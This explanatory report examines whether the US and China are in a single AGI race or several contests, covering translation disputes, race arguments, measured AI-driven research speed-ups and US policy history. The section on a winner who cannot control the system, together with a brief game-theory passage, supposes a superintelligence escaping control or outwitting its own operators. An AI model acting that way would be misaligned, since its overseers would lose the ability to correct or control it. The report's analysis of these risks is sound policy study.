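# One AI race or several: American and Chinese strategic views of AGI and their effect on policy

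## What AGI, a race and diffusion mean in this dispute

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments describe the competition between them differently. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Three months earlier, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI whose central message included the phrase "maintain an application-oriented approach", as translated in AEI's *China’s AI Strategy*. Whether the two statements describe the same contest depends a good deal on what their terms mean, including how one Chinese phrase is translated.

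### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. This definition roughly follows the wording of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, but others set the bar differently. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a machine that could do most paid jobs would qualify even if it lacked other abilities. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI". *An anon asks the question*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, defines AGI more strictly, as systems that can surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those who expect such systems within years.

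Superintelligence is a further step, to AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. American arguments about the race often shift from one to the other without marking the change. A machine as good as a competent engineer is very valuable, but a rival who builds the same machine a few months later has it too. The hope or fear of a lead that no rival could resist rests mostly on superintelligence, with AGI as a step toward it. Some definitions of AGI already assume that reaching it first brings a strategic advantage, which is a large part of the race argument. The Wire China, which considers the race story misleading, gives the most common definition of AGI as the point where AI can match or outperform people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever reaches it first.

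Definitions of AGI vary even more in China. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, has said that AGI will perform more than 80% of human capabilities. His interest is commercial. He estimates that wages make up half of the world's output and concludes that AGI would create the world's largest industry. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the state-run *Economic Daily* defined the Chinese term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition loose enough that it could arguably include a good chatbot. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is stricter. In an interview with Yuan (2025), published in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he said that such a system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act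 on values instead of passively following data.

Even when people in China use the English abbreviation "AGI", it can be hard to tell what they mean by it. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and a Chinese online handbook called "Way to AGI", which has drawn more than two million visitors. Much of the handbook is about building and making money from AI products. It contains hundreds of documents, and Qian found two that discuss AGI as a concept.

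### One Chinese term, two English ones

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), in which 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Because 通用 describes the AI, a reader can take the term to mean simply AI with many uses. In the English phrase, "general" describes the intelligence, which invites comparison with a human mind.

The Chinese term for AGI began as a counterpart to the English one. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Kuo interviews William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They credit the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising "AGI" in the early 2000s and his colleague Pei Wang with proposing the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but feared that people would misread the acronym GAI. Hannas and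 Chang consider it settled that the two terms mean the same thing. They say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, and that writers use the terms interchangeably and often print "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

Translators at Hannas and Chang's own centre, CSET, however, render the term in the Zhu interview as "general purpose AI". A note explains that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, without the resemblance to human cognition that "AGI" implies. The note cites a fuller discussion in an earlier report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022). Drawing on hundreds of documents, *China's Advanced AI Research* concluded that the term covers AI that may fall short of human intelligence, equal it or exceed it. The report held that a broadly capable machine could matter just as much without resembling a human mind, and it did not infer that Chinese ambitions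 were modest.

The choice of English translation changes what a Chinese policy document appears to commit the country to. In April 2023 a Politburo readout promoted the development of 通用人工智能 for the first time, as Heide recounts. In March 2026 China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, added a clause about exploring paths for developing it. Translating the term as "AGI" makes the clause look like a state commitment to human-level machines, as in a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Replies to the post objected that the term could instead mean "general-purpose AI", in which case the clause is about making AI more versatile. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, translates the term as "AGI" but warns that the Chinese does not necessarily have the same connotations, and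 interprets the word "exploring" as deliberate caution.

The surrounding text is usually a better guide to the term's meaning than the term itself. A couple of months after the 2023 meeting, the party newspaper *People's Daily* ran an article that referred to it and contrasted the term with "specialized AI". ChinaTalk reports that the article used the term for systems able to do multiple tasks, and described them as being in their "early stages". That favours the modest reading for that meeting. Later documents may use the term differently, and counting how often it appears in Chinese plans gives poor evidence for either side.

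### Compute, models and diffusion

An AI model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Compute means the chips and computing capacity needed to train and run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, points out that small Alibaba models now run on an iPhone and perform about as well as frontier models did a year before.

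Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer can neither see what users do with it nor take it back. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight (often called open-source), while the top American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. Companies also adapt models from other countries. Graylin recounts that the coding company Cursor presented a model as its own, then had to acknowledge that it was adapted from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

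In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which transfers abilities without transferring weights. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models, and the dispute is over doing it covertly with a competitor's. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation campaigns against its models and attributes them to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that such campaigns are serious, but that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Both practices matter to the race question because they shorten how long a lead in models stays exclusive.

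Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued a diffusion programme called AI Plus, which runs to 2035. Some American officials also put diffusion first, but they emphasise diffusion abroad. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar in 2025, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the set of layers an AI service rests on, from chips and cloud services to models and applications.

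### Four kinds of competition

People use "race" for contests that work quite differently. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, distinguishes four kinds. A "simple race" ends when one side wins by reaching a finish line first, such as the top score on a benchmark, a standard test for models. Second place is worth little unless the next side to finish can collect the same prize. Graylin doubts that leading on AI benchmarks is worth much, since the lead changes monthly and brings no durable advantage.

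An arms race has no finish line and stops only through agreement, exhaustion or war. Each side builds because the other does, keeps its work secret and tries to deny the other what it needs. This is the closest of the four to zero-sum because each side becomes less secure as the other grows stronger, although both can spend heavily and end up less safe. Second place is still worth a great deal if it is enough to deter an attack.

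Competition in innovation continues round after round, and many can win. Graylin's examples are robotics, clean energy and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A better battery from one country is useful in the other, and a competitor that copies quickly gets much of the benefit of being first.

The last kind, the platform race, is over whose technology other people build on. It has no end either, but a government that accepts this can still be just as competitive. Graylin counts it among the contests in which several winners can coexist, which seems too generous. A ministry or company that builds its services on one country's chips and models will find it costly to switch, so to that extent one platform gains what the other loses. The second-place platform can still do well, since two can coexist for many years, as Apple's and Google's phone systems have, but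 a distant third may get almost nothing. Sacks's remark about the American stack describes a platform race in which both sides are unlikely to win.

### The bomb, the Moon and electricity

The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* argues that being first to build the atomic bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built it before the United States. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, and it is less clear that coming second, or even third or fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. This had more to do with changed circumstances than with changes in the weapon. In 1945 the United States was already fighting a total war and used the bomb within weeks of testing it. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, an attacker had to expect retaliation, and the race to a finish line had become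 an arms race. For AI, the article raises the questions of whether it will be a "super weapon" that eclipses even nuclear ones, and whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle or a Cold War-like contest for advantage.

The race to the Moon had a much clearer finish line. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, American astronauts reached it in 1969, and the Soviet Union never landed a crew. The United States gained prestige but no power over the Soviet Union, whose missiles worked as well as before. So a race can have a clear end and a single winner without deciding much else. Graylin recommends the Space Race as a model because of its by-products, and lists GPS, Teflon and the forerunner of the internet. None of the three came from the flights to the Moon. A chemist at DuPont discovered Teflon in 1938, and the other two came out of military programmes.

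Electrification spread over decades, with no finish line at which one country won. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. Much of the gain came only when owners rebuilt their factories around the motors, and latecomers abroad could buy or copy the equipment. One country's electrification did not hold back another's, though relative economic power slowly shifted towards the countries that used electricity well. Chinese officials like this comparison. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. The comparison's weak point is that AI can do part of the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, whereas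 electricity could not do the work of electrical engineers. If this process ran fast enough, a small lead in AI might widen instead of closing as it would have with electricity.

### The two views

The single-race view is that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting and decisive advantage. The multiple-races view is that countries compete in several areas, such as cost, adoption and robotics, with no common endpoint.

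Both views have supporters in both countries. Among Americans, Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, while the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* holds that the United States could win the race to the frontier and still lose the broader contest.

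According to Chan, the multiple-races view is the usual one among Chinese officials. There is less recorded support in China for the single-race view. Several founders of Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, but that doesn't mean they believe the first to get it wins everything. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, came closer to that belief in February 2025 when he called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The State Council's 2017 AI plan also aimed at a "first mover advantage", which Hannas and colleagues took to imply a gap that keeps widening, because AI may come to produce better versions of itself.

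## The argument that AGI is one race with one winner

Supporters of the single-race view seldom write out every step of their argument. It has five premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. Once AI does AI research, progress speeds up sharply.
3. The leader can turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough that no rival or group of rivals can resist its holder.
4. China will pursue AGI whatever the United States does.
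5. It matters greatly which political system gets there first.

The conclusion is that the United States must get there first.

Two essays from 2024 did the most to spread this argument, according to Mateusz, a critic of it at the research group Convergence Analysis. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the first, *Situational Awareness*, in June, after OpenAI had fired him. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he had a financial interest in people believing him. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States should secure its AI laboratories against theft, build its computing clusters at home and keep a lead of perhaps two years. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a promise of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange for accepting rules on safety and non-proliferation.

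Amodei published the second essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that October. Much of it is about curing disease and reducing poverty, and only a few paragraphs discuss rival powers. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than continuing it. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He is much less certain than Aschenbrenner, calling this his "current guess" and allowing that the coalition's initial advantage might be temporary.

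### 1. AGI is near

Aschenbrenner thought AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Many leaders of frontier laboratories also expect it soon, because models have improved at a predictable rate as companies added compute and data. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if this trend continues. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical, and that further progress will require different types of models and new breakthroughs.

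Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have aged fairly well. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed them and found his accounts of computing and energy trends more convincing than his accounts of political coalitions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI now says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI is describing its own goal, but that goal is much more specific than anything the laboratories promised in 2024.

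A sceptic can still object that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and that most cognitive work, such as negotiating a legal settlement, can't be checked this way. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon match people at most cognitive work, but a weaker reason to doubt the race argument, which depends on AI becoming good at AI research, hacking and weapons design. Much of that work is easy to check, so AI could become dangerously good at it while remaining mediocre at tasks like negotiation.

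The date AGI arrives also affects the argument's use in policy more than its logic. If AGI arrives in 2040, the first country to build it might still gain a decisive advantage, but nobody could be confident that a lead held in 2026 would last until then. Mateusz similarly argues that the longer the project takes, the more the winner will depend on chance and unforeseen events.

### 2. Once AI does AI research, progress speeds up sharply

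Recursive self-improvement could become very fast, because a laboratory that can automate its researchers can run many copies of them day and night to develop a better AI researcher. Writers often call this runaway version an intelligence explosion. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI.

In 2024 the claim rested mostly on reasoning about what automated researchers would do. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the first detailed outside study of a leading laboratory. Its staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index built from many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in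 training compute was not the cause, and credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, though it considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,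 saying it was commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster.

Even so, the measured speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

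Doubling the speed of research once is a long way from an explosion. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so if a better model makes research 20% faster but the next advance takes 30% more work, progress slows down. Runaway progress requires each generation of AI to speed up research by more than the difficulty rises, and nobody has shown that this will hold for long. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. It also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but superintelligence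 within about a year of AGI remains a forecast.

A further problem is that METR studied only one American company, Anthropic. Faster research there widens the gap with China only if Chinese laboratories, which can also use AI to do research, don't speed up as much. Anthropic does have an advantage because competitors cannot query, and so cannot distil, the models behind its acceleration. It has not released these models, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. If companies increasingly keep their best models internal, copying will get harder and comparisons of public models will understate the lead.

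### 3. A short lead can become a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". People who favour racing usually use milder terms. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of the idea, objects that the advantages China would supposedly gain from AGI were left "unspecified". Mateusz takes Amodei's "robust military superiority" to mean the same as Bostrom's term, but it seems a much lower bar. In 1991 the United States had robust military superiority over every other country but could not have disarmed China without risking a nuclear war.

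Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive in war. His main comparison is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years would give as great a military advantage as the coalition had. If the intelligence explosion were rapid, "mere months" could be decisive.

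A country with a better model must still take several steps before it can defeat a rival. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. In the wider debate, the main mechanisms proposed are weapons research, hacking, an attack on nuclear forces, economic growth and alliances, which differ a lot in how long they take.

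Weapons research takes a long time to produce a military advantage, however clever the researchers, because an army has to test a new weapon, manufacture it in quantity and learn to use it. The coalition's edge over Iraq came from weapons it had already built. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the robots and factories will multiply. His argument about models then depends on who starts with more factories, energy and minerals. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive and pay less attention to manufacturing, logistics and engineering talent. China starts well ahead in robots, with 54% of the world's industrial installations, according to The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*.

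Hacking is the strongest reason to think that a lead of months could matter, because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner imagines the first superintelligences shutting down a rival's military before anyone has deployed them more widely. But the effects of a cyberattack wear off as the victim repairs its systems, so the leader would have to do something with lasting effects before the repairs are finished.

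The most valuable use of a lead in AGI would be to neutralize the rival's nuclear weapons, but this is also the most speculative part of the argument. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Some of this may become possible, but the leader would need nearly all of it to work on the first attempt, without rehearsing against the real target, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities. A rival that saw the danger could also build more missiles or prepare to launch them earlier.

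The incentive Amodei proposes would turn a lead into power through diplomacy, because governments would join the coalition to get something they cannot get elsewhere. That incentive is weaker if another country gives away something nearly as good, and The Cipher Brief reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

The side that is behind can also interfere. Jacob Stokes, the former Obama administration official who wrote the CNAS report, considers what the United States might do to stop China from reaching AGI, from espionage to missile strikes. He points out that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", as quoted in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. American data centres are no harder to bomb. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's clusters before its lead becomes permanent,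 so a visible lead that cannot yet be used is dangerous for the country that holds it.

Mateusz offers a different objection, that even an overwhelming advantage may not let a country impose its will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003 and then struggled to govern the country, but a country that led in AI and only wanted to halt China's programme would not have to govern China. Still, Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope for a lasting world order on the winner's terms, which is more like the political settlements the United States failed to achieve in those wars than like its military victories.

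### How long a lead lasts

Whether a lead is large enough for any of this depends on how fast capability grows and on the lag, which is the time the rival takes to reach the leader's earlier level. The illustrative figures below assume that capability doubles at a steady rate, so the leader's advantage equals 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

| Illustrative case | Capability doubles every | Rival's lag | Leader is ahead by |
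|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| AI speeds up research | 3 months | 6 months | 4 times |
| Copying also gets faster | 3 months | 3 months | 2 times |

In the first case, the rival is one doubling behind, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If the doubling time falls to three months and the lag stays at six, the rival is two doublings behind and the factor rises to 4. With a doubling time of one month, the factor would be 64. The core of the case for racing is that the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. But if the doubling time is three months and copying cuts the lag to three months as well, the factor returns to 2, and faster progress has not improved the leader's relative position.

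Aschenbrenner thought that American laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or the weights of a finished AGI, and use them to start its own intelligence explosion. Stealing the weights could cut China's lag to almost nothing overnight. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) argues more generally that AGI will probably follow the path of other "non-kinetic" innovations, which work through information rather than physical force, and that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to it.

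The value of a lead also depends on how long it takes to turn capability into power. Suppose again that the rival is six months behind. A cyberattack that takes one month to prepare would hit a country that has no comparable AI. But if the leader builds a missile shield that takes two years, the rival would have the same AI for the last 18 months of construction and could use that time to find ways around the shield. The leader would still get its shield first, but the rival would be much better prepared for it. Being 4 times ahead in some measure of capability also does not mean being 4 times as powerful. It could mean a large military advantage or a slightly better chatbot.

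In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) did a fuller version of this arithmetic for the economic route. He simulated competition between two economies 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years, and tracked the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. In his model, better technology makes deployment easier, the leader learns from deployment how to improve the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. The follower caught up in roughly a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion, in which the technology gap fed its own growth.

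The results depend on an assumption about how strongly a technology lead reinforces itself, so they do not show that the leader has an even chance of total dominance. Sytsma did not know the strength of this effect, so he drew the value evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5. Anything above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five runs in eight had one by assumption. The top of the range depends on a guess about copying. He started from estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that automating research could make this roughly four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation. The product (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, where 3 is the extra speed and 1.4 is the present yearly growth rate in logarithms) is about 0.5. If imitation wiped out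 the whole speed-up, it would be zero.

The model is more useful on timing. A 24-month head start produced extreme outcomes more often than a 3-month one, but the share of runs in which the follower caught up hardly changed. Whether the lead lasted depended on the feedback, not on the length of the head start. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. Economic growth alone therefore looks too slow to make a lead of a few months decisive. The claim that "mere months" would be enough has to rely on hacking or a very fast military breakthrough, both of which involve difficulties of their own.

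Waiting put the follower at a disadvantage, though. Sytsma let the follower slow the leader's research and hardware build-up once the leader was five times richer. Measures of medium strength prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 6% of the cases with one. A government that thinks an explosion is likely therefore has a reason to act before it can know whether it is right. *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith of RAND (2025), describes a similar pattern in exercises about the US government's response to an AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes.

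### 4. China will pursue AGI whatever the United States does

Aschenbrenner wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and did not claim that China was already making an all-out effort in 2024. He expected American progress to prompt this awakening, through automated software engineering, soaring company valuations and trillion-dollar clusters. On his account, China's actions therefore depend a good deal on what the United States does.

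Critics of the race argument emphasise this dependence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz recounts that the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about Beijing's intentions. Mateusz warns that such a project could provoke the race it was meant to win.

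The best reply is that the provocation will happen anyway, because American companies are building AGI for profit and in public, and rivals will see their progress even if the government doesn't launch a Manhattan Project. This is a sensible reply to people who would simply avoid talking about a race. It does less to justify a crash programme, since a government project aimed at dominance would alarm a rival more than companies seeking profit do.

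One version of the premise needs no claim about Chinese intentions, which remain disputed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry with game theory, beginning with a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. In that game, the result is the same whether China's leaders are ambitious or merely prudent. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that both sides share, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others.

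The result depends on the payoffs. In the first game, the two governments fear each other but do not much fear the technology. If both came to fear it, the payoffs would change, and the conclusion would no longer hold "whatever the United States does."

### 5. It matters which political system gets there first

No dictatorship has so far been permanent, because soldiers can refuse to fire, rivals can stage coups and populations can revolt. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could change this, because a ruler with obedient robotic police and AI that monitors every citizen for dissent would no longer need anyone's cooperation. He says he doesn't know which values are right, so his argument doesn't depend on American values being better. He wants a world that can still correct its mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent. Amodei has a similar worry about surveillance and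 propaganda, and sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy unless people fight for it.

The fear is hard to dispute, but robotic police would obey an elected president just as well. One of the main dangers Mateusz lists is that the race could concentrate power in a small group of American officials and AI developers, and so erode the democracy it was meant to protect. Amodei has since taken up this problem in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Someone would have to enforce this limit against the winner, which would be the most powerful government in the world.

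Someone can also think a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one and still prefer that nobody win. Mateusz distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that it would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to have a decisive advantage. The second is that pursuing this advantage is the country's best option, given how rivals would react. The five premises support the first claim fairly directly. But the conclusion that the United States must build AGI first depends on the second, which requires a reason to rule out an agreement that neither side will build it.

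Aschenbrenner thinks that a treaty would be unstable because a country that cheated could rush through an intelligence explosion and be too far ahead to catch within months. This follows only if a lead of a few months is decisive. If rivals can copy advances quickly and turning capability into power takes years, a country gains much less by cheating, and the other side has time to find out and respond.

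### A winner who cannot control the system

The arguments so far assume that the country that builds superintelligence will control it. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy mainly because he thinks that country would not control it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argues that it would lead both countries to cut corners on safety, resulting in a "suicide race" that both lose massively if either one crosses the finish line.

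The objection gets stronger as the claims for superintelligence get bigger. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies. A system that could outwit the whole Chinese military could presumably outwit its American operators too. Someone who expects only modest AI has less reason to worry about control, but also little reason to expect a decisive advantage. Sytsma's simulations do not model loss of control, and he describes his results as conditional on avoiding it.

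Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is real and sees it as a reason to build a larger lead. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the critical moment, while one that barely wins after racing at full speed may have only a "pyrrhic victory". This argument is coherent if the lead is long enough and the leader is willing to use it to slow down. His example of a necessary delay is six months, which would use up a six-month lead. He writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The Cipher Brief put the American lead in 2026 at two to three months.

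## Which American companies and officials hold this view, and how it has changed

Americans who talk about winning an AI race with China use the word "race" for at least three different aims, and many of them don't accept the argument that Aschenbrenner and Amodei make. Some want to build AGI before China does, an aim that influenced policy under President Biden and that Anthropic still argues for. Others, including David Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia, want market share, and would count it as a win if most of the world used American technology. Others say only that America must beat China, usually while asking the government for contracts, energy, access to data or lighter rules. The aim affects policy because a government racing to AGI would keep its best chips out of China, while one competing for market share might allow their sale there.

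### From China's 2017 plan to the Biden years

The American reaction began in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the defence consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS suggested in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the contest over AI could matter more than the space race. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

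Most of the early talk of an AI race had little to do with AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. He had an obvious reason to shift attention to China, since he was testifying because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. That same year, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. A year later the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also flagged the idea of an "AI arms race". The institute recalls in *US China AI Race* that the idea's loudest supporters were mostly in the technology industry and the defence establishment.

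The idea gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI companies and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still far less than the commission wanted.

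In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the Cairo Review, the thinking behind this shifted during 2021 and 2022 from stopping anyone from misusing advanced AI to stopping China from reaching AGI first. Transformer, drawing on WIRED's reporting, says some of the people involved had thought about very powerful AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who became a White House technology adviser. After ChatGPT, the belief that AGI was close and would give its first owner lasting dominance became popular in Washington policy circles.

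It is harder to establish how far the whole administration shared this belief. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's top officials always came back to China in private, and weighed each decision by whether it would stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage, in which officials also mention ethics, misinformation and job losses as lesser concerns. The passage is the reporters' summary of private conversations and doesn't mention AGI. It shows that the administration badly wanted to stay ahead, but not what most of its members thought they were racing towards.

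The same administration also imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Someone who expects AGI soon has a reason to support both policies, since a machine that powerful would be dangerous both in China and at home. Chhabra, who served under Biden, later joined Anthropic as its head of national security. In December 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the Biden administration had not taken action "decisive or rapid enough" to extend the American lead (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

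### Market share under Trump

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to free American companies from rules their Chinese rivals might not face. Sacks still described a race with China, but he wanted the world to run on American technology, which doesn't require AGI. His colleague Sriram Krishnan thought events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea that AGI was imminent.

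If AGI is a long way off, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to worry about losing customers. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, supported controls on the most advanced chips but also saw an opportunity to spread technology based on American hardware. Amodei said at the same event that selling China the chips under discussion was "mortgaging our future as a country".

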